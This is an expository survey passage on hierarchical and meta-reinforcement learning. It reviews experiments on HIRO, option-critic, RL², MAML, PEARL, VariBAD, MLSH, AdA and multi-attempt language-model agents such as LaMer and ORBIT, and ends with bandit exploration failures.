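In HIRO, a single number sets both how often the high-level policy chooses a subgoal and how many steps each of its training examples covers. Nachum and colleagues varied the two separately. Cutting the length of the training examples from ten steps to one badly hurt performance in the corridor and large-block tasks, but any length above one worked about equally well. Choosing subgoals less often made no difference in the corridor and tended to help in the other three tasks. However, an agent that chose a new subgoal at every step often made some progress, while agents without a hierarchy made none, so the length of the high-level decisions explained only part of the gap between agents with and without a hierarchy.

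The next experiment tested whether an ordinary agent could learn these tasks if another agent did the exploring. Nachum and colleagues trained a "shadow" agent with a single policy over joint torques. It drew 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from that of a hierarchical agent trained alongside it. They also gave it *multi-step rewards*, meaning each value update adds up the rewards from several steps before relying on an estimate for the rest. The shadow agent did about as well as the hierarchical one in three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. An agent that had multi-step rewards but collected all its own data made no real progress, so the shadow agent also needed the hierarchical agent's experience.

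Finally, they built two exploration methods with no high-level policy. *Explore & Exploit* trains one agent on the task and another to reach randomly chosen places, and switches between them at random every few steps. *Switching Ensemble* trains five agents on the task and switches among them. Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks, but Explore & Exploit fell short in the block maze and Switching Ensemble in the large-block task.

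Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from better exploration. The shadow experiment is convincing evidence for this because it holds the source of experience fixed and changes only the form of the learner. But the alternatives still had some structure. Each kept several policies in separate networks, and performance dropped when Nachum and colleagues merged those networks into one.

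### Options that stop learning

Even if exploration explains most of HIRO's advantage, we still need to explain why option-critic performs better as the designer adds options. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) traced this improvement to a fault in how the options learn. They trained agents with one, two, four and eight options in the four-room grid, using the original settings and 350 random seeds.

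Liu and Jing first proved that if the agent uses the same values to choose options and to decide when to stop them, the learned termination rule tends toward stopping at every step. If the high-level policy explores but the stopping test does not, the rule can block that exploration, and in the worst case losses keep growing in proportion to training time. They then forced every option to stop after one step, which removes any benefit from acting over longer periods. In a version of the task that penalized the agent for every step, going from one option to eight cut the expected time to the goal from 963 steps to 117 with learned termination and to 123 with forced stopping. With the original sparse reward, learned termination took 12 to 24% fewer steps than forced stopping with two options, but 11 to 37% more with eight.

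So the extra options helped even when they lasted only one step. Liu and Jing traced this to the options' internal policies. At the original settings, each update multiplies an action's estimated advantage by 250 when adjusting its probability. If four actions start out equally likely and one seems better by 0.032, a single update raises its probability above 99.9%. The agent then almost never tries the other three, and further updates to the favoured action are close to zero. Early value estimates are poor, so which action is favoured is close to arbitrary. Liu and Jing use the term *policy necrosis* for cases where an option has committed to a wrong action in a state and has effectively stopped learning there. In a typical option, this had happened in about 59% of states.

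Adding options did not improve the individual options, and the figure was still about 59% with eight of them. But different options got stuck in different places, so it became unlikely that all of them would fail in the same state. The table shows this for the hardest version of the grid, in which half of all moves send the agent to a random square.

| Options | States where every option is stuck on a wrong action | States where the agent picks a stuck option although a good one exists | Expected steps to the goal |
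|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 0% | 960 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 17.6% | 876 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 32.9% | 509 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 42.7% | 221 |

The options' failures overlap somewhat, since all eight fail together in more than the 1.5% of states expected if failures were independent. With eight options, the main remaining problem is the high-level policy, which picks a stuck option in more than 40% of states even though a better one is available.

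Liu and Jing confirmed the diagnosis with a simple change. Halfway through training on the sparse-reward task, they made some agents choose a random action 10% of the time from then on. They switched this randomness off for testing. With one option, agents trained with the added randomness needed 55 steps on average, compared with 307 for the others, and the change helped on all 350 seeds. Agents with eight options and no added randomness needed 56 steps, about the same as agents with one option and the added randomness. Among agents trained with the added randomness, having more options made performance slightly worse.

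The extreme settings are only part of the explanation. In a version of the grid with continuous movement and neural networks, Liu and Jing used a setting 500 times milder in one of two environments, and a single option without extra exploration still nearly always ran out of time. But all of this evidence comes from one floor plan with one goal. Bacon and colleagues penalised overly certain internal policies in their Atari experiments, which should make necrosis less common there, but nobody has yet run Liu and Jing's test on those games. The test requires knowing which actions are acceptable in every state, which is feasible only in small environments.

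### What defenders of hierarchy can answer

A defender of sub-policies can accept both sets of experiments and still object that they left out the main reason for having sub-policies, which is to reuse them on other tasks. Every agent learned only one task, so it did all the work of discovering its sub-policies and never used them on a second. Klissarov and colleagues compare this to programming. Someone with unlimited time and only one program to write might do best in assembly language, while software libraries are useful because programmers reuse them. Nachum and colleagues themselves noted that they had not tested transfer and that hierarchy might help there.

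They also tested only high-level policies that chose again after a fixed number of steps, whereas an option can in principle last exactly as long as its part of the task. Liu and Jing's results weaken this objection for options trained purely on return, since those tend not to last at all. Their proof does not cover methods that add a deliberation cost or train the termination condition on something other than return.

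How much sub-policies help also depends on the task. In 2017 experiments, Klissarov and colleagues put slippery blocks in the path of a hopping robot, and only agents with options learned to get past them. These agents used one option for ordinary hopping and both to cross a block. Options helped less on the standard tasks, which only require a steady gait. This fits the idea that sub-policies are most useful when a task has distinct parts, but the evidence is thin because the experiment used only two options and one custom obstacle course.

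Another reply is that exploration cannot explain gains in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) argues that shorter horizons help offline methods scale, and it distinguishes two kinds. Multi-step rewards shorten only the value horizon, the number of updates it takes for information about reward to reach earlier states. A hierarchy also shortens the policy horizon, the distance to the goal the policy is aiming for, by setting subgoals. If this is right, the multi-step rewards in the 2019 experiments replace only part of what a hierarchy offers. However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening the horizon can discard information the agent needs to identify the best policy.

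The direct evidence for reuse is weaker than the argument for it. Option-critic recovered faster than agents without options after the goal moved, which suggests reuse, but Bacon and colleagues ran those agents at the same extreme setting that causes necrosis, so they may have been stuck too. Eysenbach and colleagues found that starting from a DIAYN skill sped up learning on three robot tasks, but their comparison left out the experience used to learn the skills. They assumed that this experience was free or would be spread across many tasks. When the HIRO researchers trained the lower level first and then froze it, the ant did better at gathering apples but worse on the harder navigation tasks, which required different movements at different stages.

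A fairer test would give the agent without a hierarchy good exploration and multi-step rewards, and train both agents on a long series of related tasks. It would count all the experience each agent used, including what the hierarchical agent needed to find its sub-policies. Reuse would count as a benefit only if the hierarchical agent's total grew more slowly with each new task.

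## Meta-reinforcement learning: training an agent to adapt

Sub-policies should help when an agent faces many related tasks. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) is meant for the same situation, but it trains how an agent adapts to a new task. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) illustrates this with a robot chef that arrives in an unfamiliar kitchen, where the pots and spices are out of sight. Learning to cook there from scratch would take too long and could be dangerous. By training in many kitchens, the robot can instead learn how to find its way around a new one.

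### Two loops

In the *inner loop*, the agent adapts to a single task over several episodes, which together make up a *trial*. In the *outer loop*, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters θ so that the inner loop works better on average. If *p(c)* is again the task distribution and each trial has *H* episodes, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[\,\sum_{h=K+1}^{H} G_h(\theta, c)\right]$$

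where G_h is the return in episode *h* of the trial. The first *K* episodes are free practice and don't count. If *K* is zero, the agent has to earn reward while it is still finding out about the task. A larger *K* lets it take more risks early on, which suits a robot in a laboratory better than one in a customer's home.

The sum over episodes distinguishes this from ordinary training on many tasks, because what the agent discovers in the first episode can raise its return in all the later ones. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective therefore encourages early exploration, even though it contains no separate reward for exploring.

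### A bandit with two arms

A two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, is about the simplest task that rewards adaptation. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A coin flip before each trial decides which arm is which, and each pull is a one-step episode.

A policy without memory earns 0.5 per pull on average, because whichever arm it prefers is the good one in only half of all trials. Now let the agent remember its last pull and follow a simple rule: stay after a reward and switch after none. The first pull is still a guess. If the agent guessed right, it gets a reward and stays with probability 0.9. If it guessed wrong, it gets nothing and switches with probability 0.9. Either way, it has a 90% chance of making its second pull on the good arm, so the expected reward is

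$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

This rule's expected reward never exceeds 0.82 per pull, because it uses only the result of the last pull. An agent that tallies the evidence from every pull can do better. A reward is evidence for the arm the agent pulled, and a failure is equally strong evidence for the other arm. After three pulls, there is a 0.972 probability that most of the evidence favours the good arm, so choosing the favoured arm gives an expected reward of about 0.88 on the fourth pull.

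The agent gives up no reward by exploring here, because both arms are equally informative. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used an eleven-armed bandit in which the agent has to give up immediate reward to get information. Nine arms give a reward of 1 and one gives 5. The eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount reveals which arm gives 5. The agent has five pulls. Pulling the eleventh arm first yields only 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the others, but it lets the agent collect 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an expected total of 20.55. Trying the other arms one by one until it finds the best would yield 11 on average. The trained agent learned to pull the informative arm once and then stick with the best arm.

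### Adapting through memory

That agent used a design that Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, also proposed. The name, pronounced "RL squared", refers to using one reinforcement learning algorithm to train another. The agent is a recurrent neural network, which carries a *hidden state*, a list of numbers, from one step to the next. At each step the network updates this state:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1},\, s_t,\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1},\, d_{t-1})$$

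The inputs are the current state of the environment, the previous action, the reward that followed it, and a flag *d* that marks the end of an episode. The network uses h_t to choose an action. The environment resets after each episode, but the hidden state resets only when a new task begins. In the outer loop, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights θ to raise the total reward per trial.

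After training, the weights stay fixed, so any adaptation has to happen in the hidden state. For the two-armed bandit, the hidden state only needs to keep a running count of the evidence. Reward therefore guides the outer loop during training, and the agent also uses it as an observation in the inner loop. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs but still used it for training, the agent performed at chance level, even on the bandit with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

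Duan and colleagues compared RL² with hand-designed methods on bandits whose arms had random probabilities. With five arms and ten pulls, RL² earned 6.7 on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a classic method for this problem. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² fell behind, earning 438.9 against 463.7. The network matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to copy that method's choices, so RL² fell behind because the outer loop had failed to find a strategy that the network could represent.

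The network can learn a procedure that differs from the algorithm that trained it. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the payout probabilities drifted during each trial, quickly in some and slowly in others. The agent relied more on recent rewards when the drift was fast, as if it had raised its own learning rate, although its weights were frozen. In another experiment, each trial used two unfamiliar images, one of which always earned a reward. Successful agents chose correctly from the second attempt onwards, whichever image they had tried first. But even with the best architecture and settings, only 43% of training runs produced such an agent.

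### Adapting through gradients

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, left the inner loop as ordinary training and had the outer loop learn where that training should start. Their method is known as MAML. Let J_c(θ) be the expected return on task *c*. The agent collects some episodes with its starting weights θ and takes a gradient step:

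$$\phi_c = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J_c(\theta)$$

It then collects more episodes with the adapted weights φ_c. The outer loop changes the starting weights to improve the return *after* adaptation:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_c J_c(\phi_c)$$

Here α and β are step sizes. The outer gradient has to account for how a change in θ alters the inner step, so MAML differentiates through the inner gradient update.

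Unlike pretraining on all the tasks and then fine-tuning, MAML chooses a starting point for its return after adaptation, even if it is a bad policy beforehand. Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ, and its return is −θ² on task A and −4(θ − 10)² on task B. Pretraining picks the value with the best total return before adaptation, which is θ = 8, with a total of −80. One gradient step from there, with step size α = 1/8, solves task B but only moves θ to 6 on task A, for a return of −36. MAML picks θ = 0, where the total return before adaptation is −400, but task A is already solved and one step solves task B.

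Finn and colleagues tested MAML on simulated robots that had to run at an unknown target speed or in an unknown direction. They gave the agent 20 or 40 episodes per gradient step. It adapted well after one step, and faster than an agent pretrained on the same tasks. Pretraining was sometimes worse than starting from random weights.

The inner loop still needs enough episodes for a reasonable gradient estimate. Beck and colleagues point out that a MAML robot might touch a hot stove several times before it learned to stop, whereas a memory-based robot could learn to avoid it after one touch. On the two-armed bandit, the simplest policy-gradient step multiplies the update by the reward, so an unrewarded pull leaves the policy unchanged, even though it is as informative as a rewarded one. Subtracting an average reward first fixes this particular problem. MAML adapts more slowly, but its inner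 loop can keep learning when a task is unlike anything in training.

### Inferring the task

A third approach has the agent estimate which task it faces and act on the estimate. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou et al., 2019) introduced a version called PEARL, which represents the task by a short list of numbers, *z*. An inference network takes the agent's experience so far as input and outputs a probability distribution over *z*. The agent draws one value at the start of an episode, acts as if it were correct until the episode ends, and then updates the distribution. Keeping to one guess makes exploration consistent, since the agent goes all the way to one possible goal instead of switching between several.

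PEARL trains the policy separately from task inference, so it can reuse old experience. Rakelly and colleagues report that earlier methods needed 20 to 100 times as much training experience as PEARL on six simulated robot benchmarks.

An agent that acts on a single guess ignores how uncertain that guess is. After one pull of the two-armed bandit, the agent should be 90% confident about which arm is better. If it draws a guess from this belief, it still picks the less likely arm 10% of the time, and its expected reward on the second pull is about 0.76, compared with 0.82 if it always picks the more likely arm.

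*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) therefore gives the policy the whole belief. A recurrent network turns the agent's experience into a mean and a variance for each number in *z*, and the policy receives both at every step. To make *z* describe the task, VariBAD trains a second network, the decoder, to predict the trial's rewards and state changes from *z*, including future ones. The agent doesn't need the decoder after training. Without the decoder and its training signal, VariBAD would be essentially the same as RL².

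When a goal is hidden in a five-by-five grid, an agent that guesses a square, walks there and guesses again revisits many squares. Such an agent took six episodes to match one that had been told where the goal was. VariBAD, which acts on a full belief about where the goal might be, searched systematically and matched the informed agent by the third episode. This is close to the behaviour of a Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected return given correct beliefs about the possible tasks. Zintgraf and colleagues could also watch the belief change through the decoder, whose predicted chance of reward on each square fell to zero once the agent had visited that square and found nothing. This is useful to an observer, although the policy may not use everything that the decoder can extract.

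On simulated robots, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, while PEARL did well from the third. But the tests were narrow, because in two of the four environments the agent only had to find out whether to run forwards or backwards.

| Method | What the outer loop trains | What changes during a task | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | A recurrent network | Hidden state | Every step |
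| MAML | Starting weights | Policy weights | After a batch of episodes |
| PEARL | A policy and an inference network | Belief about the task, and the guess drawn from it | Between episodes |
| VariBAD | A policy, an inference network and a decoder | Belief about the task | Every step |

### Multi-task training and fine-tuning

Multi-task reinforcement learning also uses a task distribution, but it gives the agent a label identifying the task it faces. On the two-armed bandit, such an agent would know the good arm and earn 0.9 from the first pull. A meta-RL agent has to work out which task it faces, so it must learn to explore as well as to act. Beck and colleagues consider multi-task training the easier problem for this reason. However, a label helps only if the agent can interpret it. An agent trained on tasks numbered 1 to 50 can learn nothing from the label "task 51", though it might learn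 a great deal from a few observed rewards.

Fine-tuning resembles the inner loop of MAML, and the two can use identical update rules. But ordinary pretraining optimises performance before fine-tuning, while MAML optimises performance after it. Meta-RL also takes more resources up front, so it makes most sense when an agent will have to adapt often. Even then, it isn't always worthwhile. Beck and colleagues cite work showing that when training tasks or inner-loop data are scarce, it can be better to leave out the inner step during training and adapt only at test time, which amounts to pretraining and fine-tuning.

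### When does a response count as learning?

Formally, an RL² agent with frozen weights is just a policy that depends on its history. The agent that had to reach a printer through one of two identical-looking halls is also such a policy, but it would be odd to say that it learned something by remembering which hall it was in.

One way to distinguish learning from other uses of memory is by what the agent remembers. Zintgraf and colleagues note that hidden state can generally change at every step, while in meta-RL the hidden part is the task, which stays fixed for the whole trial. On this view, an agent is learning when it remembers which arm gives more reward, but tracking its position when it remembers which hall it is in. The distinction is helpful but not sharp, because in Wang and colleagues' drifting bandits the better arm could change halfway through a trial, and the agent's response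 still looks like learning.

Another way is to look for improvement. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "in-context improvement" for performance that rises as relevant experience accumulates in the agent's context while its weights stay fixed. An observer could test for this by running an agent repeatedly on one new task, first normally and then with its memory cleared between episodes. If it improves only in the first case, the improvement depends on what it remembers. The stay-or-switch rule passes this test, improving from 0.5 to 0.82. It seems right to count this as learning, but the word then implies little, because the rule can learn only one fact and a programmer could write it in two lines.

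In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) examined what this kind of improvement requires. They trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on three-armed bandits with no bonus for exploring, and scored it on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play. When each bandit lasted 30 episodes on average, the agent scored 0.70. When the bandit changed after every episode, it scored 0.04, indistinguishable from chance. Cutting the context window from 1,024 tokens to 32 also reduced the score to about chance. So the agent needed both memory and a task that lasted long enough for memory to help.

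Rentschler and Roberts expected a third requirement, that training give credit for rewards in later episodes, but removing this credit barely affected the bandit results. They suggest that the agent already varied its choices when it had little evidence, which produced some exploration by accident. On a grid world, where exploring takes several coordinated steps, removing the credit lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

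A stricter standard would depend on how the agent improves. Moeini and colleagues describe a hypothesis that early memory-based agents identified the training tasks most similar to the current one and behaved as they would have in those tasks. Such an agent improves with experience, but only by selecting among behaviours it already has. Tests on familiar kinds of task cannot distinguish it from an agent that works out new behaviour, because both would do well.

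### Sharing sub-policies across tasks

A high-level policy also selects among existing behaviours, and *Meta Learning Shared Hierarchies* (Frans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) uses this to combine hierarchical and meta-reinforcement learning. Its agent, MLSH, shares a small set of sub-policies across all tasks. A high-level policy picks one of them every *N* steps, and the agent learns this high-level policy from scratch for each new task. The inner loop learns the high-level policy, and the outer loop improves the shared sub-policies. The best sub-policies are defined as those that let a new high-level policy earn the most reward over its time on a task.

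Training repeats the following cycle:

1. Draw a task and reset the high-level policy to random weights.
2. Train only the high-level policy for a while, with the sub-policies fixed. This is the warm-up.
3. Train the high-level policy and the sub-policies together for a limited number of updates.

The warm-up matters because a random high-level policy gives the sub-policies misleading feedback. If there are two destinations and the high-level policy chooses between two sub-policies at random, each sub-policy runs equally often for both destinations, and the best either can do is head for the midpoint. Once the high-level policy has learned which destination is correct, one sub-policy can specialise in each destination. The joint phase has to be short because the high-level policy was trained for the old sub-policies, and it becomes a worse guide as they change.

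Frans and colleagues tested almost exactly this case. The agent saw two points but not which of them gave a reward, and MLSH learned one sub-policy for moving to each. A single policy trained on all the tasks always went to the same point and earned half the possible reward. An RL² agent did the same, which is surprising because an agent that finds no reward at one point can infer that it is at the other. RL² can represent the strategy of trying one point and then switching, so the outer loop is again the likely cause. Without the warm-up, both of MLSH's sub-policies went to the same point at first and only slowly learned to go to different ones.

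As in HIRO, fixed intervals keep MLSH's sub-policies from shrinking to single steps, and training on tasks that need different behaviour helps keep the sub-policies different from one another. In the four-room grid, MLSH learned to reach an unseen goal faster than the same learning algorithm did from scratch, while option-critic did about as well as its own from-scratch baseline.

The best evidence for reuse comes from a simulated humanoid. It trained on two tasks, walking forwards upright and crawling backwards under an obstacle, and was then tested on a new task that required one after the other. With its sub-policies fixed in advance, MLSH scored 14,333. A single policy trained on the same two tasks scored 6,055, and one without that training scored −643. The comparison with the trained single policy is fairer, because both agents had practised the component movements. In another test,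 a four-legged robot used sub-policies from simpler walking tasks to cross an obstacle course with a sparse reward. It scored 193. An agent starting from scratch scored 0, but it had no earlier practice at walking.

MLSH adapts much more slowly than RL² because its inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning, with 2,000 steps of experience per update and often dozens of updates per task. It also doesn't quite optimise its stated objective, which counts all the reward an agent earns on a task, including while the high-level policy is still learning. MLSH trains its sub-policies only for return within an episode after the warm-up. If one set of sub-policies allowed much faster learning and another gave slightly better final performance, training would favour the second. Frans and colleagues chose this shortcut because optimising over a whole trial would have required far more experience.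 *Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning of Transferable Meta-Skills for Embodied Navigation* (2019) keeps MLSH's reset and warm-up but updates the shared sub-policies with a gradient-based meta-learning method, which brings the outer loop closer to MAML.

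## How far fast adaptation carries to new tasks

Most of the meta-RL agents described so far adapted to tasks very similar to their training tasks. Researchers hope meta-RL can produce agents that quickly learn almost anything. To test for this ability, they need tasks that the training distribution *p(c)* would rarely or never produce.

Even on such tasks, an agent can score highly without adapting if its existing skills happen to apply. The most useful experiments therefore measure how its performance changes from one attempt to the next.

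### A very large task distribution

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes the most ambitious early attempt at broad adaptation, a DeepMind agent called AdA. AdA sees a simulated 3D world called XLand through a first-person camera. Each task combines a landscape, some objects, a goal and a set of *production rules*. For example, a rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they come close together. The designers can hide all or part of a rule, so AdA has to find out by experiment which objects to combine. A wrong combination can use up an object it needs. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets and AdA keeps its memory.

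The team credited AdA's adaptation to three ingredients:

1. **A vast and varied task distribution.** XLand allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and the main single-player agent drew on a pool of 25 billion. Agents trained on a pool of 200 million did worse on new tasks, and the difference was greater for larger networks.
2. **A memory based on attention.** AdA uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which can look back at individual past moments. A plain recurrent network, which has to compress everything into one hidden state, failed to adapt in XLand. Adding attention to it recovered most of the transformer's advantage.
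3. **An automatic curriculum.** Most randomly drawn tasks are too hard or too easy to teach the agent much. The curriculum kept selecting tasks at the edge of AdA's current ability, and this worked far better than drawing tasks at random.

Extra attempts improved AdA's score on more than 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks from the training distribution. It kept improving up to 13 attempts, although it had never had more than six in training. Its first attempts were as good as those of an agent trained to make only one, so learning to adapt had not made them worse.

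The team then compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed tasks. Both improved with practice, and AdA improved at least as quickly as the human players. They reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rate of improvement is a better comparison than the final score. But AdA had already trained for 100 billion steps in XLand, so "human timescale" describes only how quickly it adapted afterwards.

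The hand-designed tasks were new to AdA, but they used the same kinds of object, goal and rule as its training tasks. People could solve a few that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. A single task is weak evidence, but it suggests that AdA had learned to run the kinds of experiment that XLand usually rewards rather than to experiment in general.

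### Language models with several attempts

AdA was trained from scratch, only in XLand. A language model starts with broad knowledge from pretraining, which might help it adapt to a wider range of tasks. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* with LaMer, a method for training a language model over several linked attempts at a task. They used Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters.

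In LaMer, the model gets up to three attempts at a task and stops when it succeeds. After a failure, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The reflection and the record of the attempt stay in its context. If the attempts are numbered from 0 to *N* − 1, an action at step *t* of attempt *n* gets credit for

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

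Here g_t is the discounted reward remaining in the current attempt, and g_0 is the whole return of a later attempt. The factor γ_traj, normally 0.6, discounts later attempts. If the first attempt earns nothing and the second has a return of 1, ordinary reinforcement learning gives the actions in the first attempt no credit, while LaMer gives them 0.6 because they may have uncovered something useful. The model also learns to write better reflections, since each reflection gets credit for the attempt that follows it.

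Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with four ordinary reinforcement learning methods. The table shows the strongest, GiGPO, which is related to GRPO. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Environment | Ordinary RL, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary RL, within three attempts | LaMer, within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
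| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

After three attempts, LaMer was ahead by about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) On the first attempt, it was behind on MineSweeper and Webshop. Unlike AdA, LaMer seems to have traded some immediate success for more learning, which is a disadvantage when a first mistake has serious consequences. Both methods used the same number of attempts per training update, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because its attempts have to run one after another.

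The written reflections matter a great deal in Sokoban. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the record of earlier attempts in the context, success within three attempts fell to 34.8%, well below ordinary reinforcement learning. With only the reflections, it was 56.4%. Giving credit across attempts therefore cannot explain the Sokoban gain by itself. The player can see everything in Sokoban, so the main thing the model can carry forward from one attempt to the next is a better plan. In Webshop, removing the reflections made almost no difference.

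Jiang and colleagues also tested LaMer outside its training tasks. With more boxes in Sokoban or more mines in MineSweeper, both LaMer and an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did worse, but LaMer stayed ahead by about 10 points at the hardest Sokoban setting and about 5 at the hardest MineSweeper setting. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, they trained the agents on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. LaMer succeeded in 81% of chores that involved cooling an object, compared with 58% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and in 50% of those that involved placing two objects, compared with 36%.

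LaMer did better than the ordinary agent on new kinds of chore, but its average success still fell from 94% on the kinds it was trained on to 66% on the new ones. The ordinary agent's fell from 83% to 47%. The new chores were also fairly close to the old ones, since the training set included heating an object and putting it away.

### Games absent from training

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, set a harder test. They used their method, ORBIT, to train Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, then tested them on two different games, navigating an unknown maze and cracking a code in Mastermind. The model had three attempts at the same maze or code, and training rewarded it for the number of successful attempts. ORBIT has no separate reflection step, although the researchers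 did instruct the model to use what it had learned in earlier attempts.

The comparison agent trained on the same five games but earned reward for one attempt at a time. The table shows success rates on the third attempt for the eight-billion-parameter model.

| Unseen game | Before training on games | Ordinary RL | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Mastermind | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

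ORBIT's success rate rose with each attempt on both games, while the ordinary agent's levelled off or fell. Mastermind, like Wordle, gives feedback on how close a guess was. Familiarity with Wordle can't explain ORBIT's result, though, because the ordinary agent had also practised Wordle and ended up worse at Mastermind than before. This is good evidence that training over linked attempts can teach something that carries over to a new game.

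The maze result is less clear-cut, because ordinary training produced about two-thirds of the improvement and most of the change in exploration. After failing once, the original model visited 1.6 new states on its second attempt, the ordinarily trained agent 4.1 and the ORBIT agent 4.7.

ORBIT's Mastermind play was also far from expert. The code has three different digits from 1 to 6, so there are only 120 possible codes, and the model gets up to nine guesses across its three attempts. A player who used all the feedback could always find the code within nine guesses, yet the model failed on 41% of its third attempts.

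Larger models adapted better. When Lin and colleagues increased model size from four to eight to fourteen billion parameters, success rose most on the third attempt. It rose only modestly on the first, where the largest model sometimes did worse. The researchers suggest that larger models use the first attempt to gather information. In AdA, too, a larger network helped more when the agent had more attempts. The largest ORBIT model matched GPT-5.2, a leading model at the end of 2025, on the two games. However, to compare model sizes, Lin and colleagues picked the version of each model that scored best on the third attempt at the test games themselves, which probably inflates those scores somewhat.

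An agent can also succeed on a new kind of task without adapting much. In *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm succeeded more than half the time on families of tasks absent from its training, well ahead of earlier meta-RL methods. METTA's memory is a small model that keeps training during the episode. When Najar and colleagues switched that training off, success barely changed on ML10, one of the two main sets of robot tasks. The robot could see where the goal was, so it mainly had to recognise what kind of task it faced. In a maze with sparse rewards, the same change caused a large drop. METTA could still adapt to some extent in both tests, because it carried summaries from one episode to the next, but the ML10 result suggests that much of its success on new robot tasks came from skills that applied directly.

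### Higher scores and greedier choices

LaMer and ORBIT improved average success, but an average can hide occasional serious failures. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, looked for such failures in language models trained on bandits. Their models saw how often they had pulled each of five arms and the average reward from each, then reasoned in text about which to pull next. Some learned from the bandit's own rewards. Others learned to imitate UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard method that pulls the arm with the highest value of

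$$Q_t(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(a)}}$$

Q_t(a) is the average reward from arm *a* so far, N_t(a) is the number of times the agent has pulled it, *t* is the total number of pulls, and C sets how much the agent explores. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It grows slowly while an arm goes unused, so UCB eventually tries every arm again.

Training worked by the usual measures. Over 300 pulls, six times as many as in training, a seven-billion-parameter model's average reward rose from 0.79 to 1.01 when it learned from the bandit's rewards, and to 1.05 when it was rewarded for matching UCB's choices. UCB itself scored 1.04. The improvement also carried over to bandits with a different type of reward, although the results varied more.

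But a purely greedy rule, which always pulls the arm with the best average so far, also scored 1.01. Chen and colleagues therefore counted how often each agent stopped choosing the best arm altogether. The original model never did so in the second half of its 64 test runs. It happened in three runs each for the model trained on the bandit's rewards and for UCB, six for the model trained to match UCB, and 16 for the greedy rule. The difference between three and six runs could easily be chance. The contrast with the original model is a little stronger, but that model avoided the problem partly by continuing to pull worse arms, which is why it earned less.

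The models' written reasoning gives a better reason to take the problem seriously. The model trained to match UCB usually wrote down a slightly different bonus:

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log (N_t(a)+1)}{N_t(a)}}$$

The model's version of the bonus depends only on how often the agent has pulled that arm. If C is 0.5 and the agent has pulled an arm once, UCB's bonus for it is about 0.99 after 50 total pulls and 1.19 after 300, while the model's stays at 0.42. The agent may therefore never again pull an arm that does badly on its first pull. Chen and colleagues explain that late in a run UCB mostly picks the arm with the best average, so a model can match most of its choices without learning what makes it explore.

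Another model learned by copying worked examples of the UCB calculation, all from bandits with rewards of 0 or 1. On bandits with negative rewards, it made systematic arithmetic mistakes. The UCB formula works just as well with negative numbers, so the failure came from the model's training examples.

These findings are compatible with those of Jiang and colleagues, who measured how varied each agent's attempts were. The original language model's attempts varied most, the ordinary trained agent's varied least, and LaMer's were in between. Training across several attempts seems to preserve some of the exploration that reinforcement learning otherwise removes, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent explores enough.

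### Learning rules that transfer

The outer loop can also produce a learning algorithm that trains new agents. Researchers normally write such algorithms by hand. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh and colleagues, 2020), a rule learned only on toy environments trained agents to play Atari games reasonably well.

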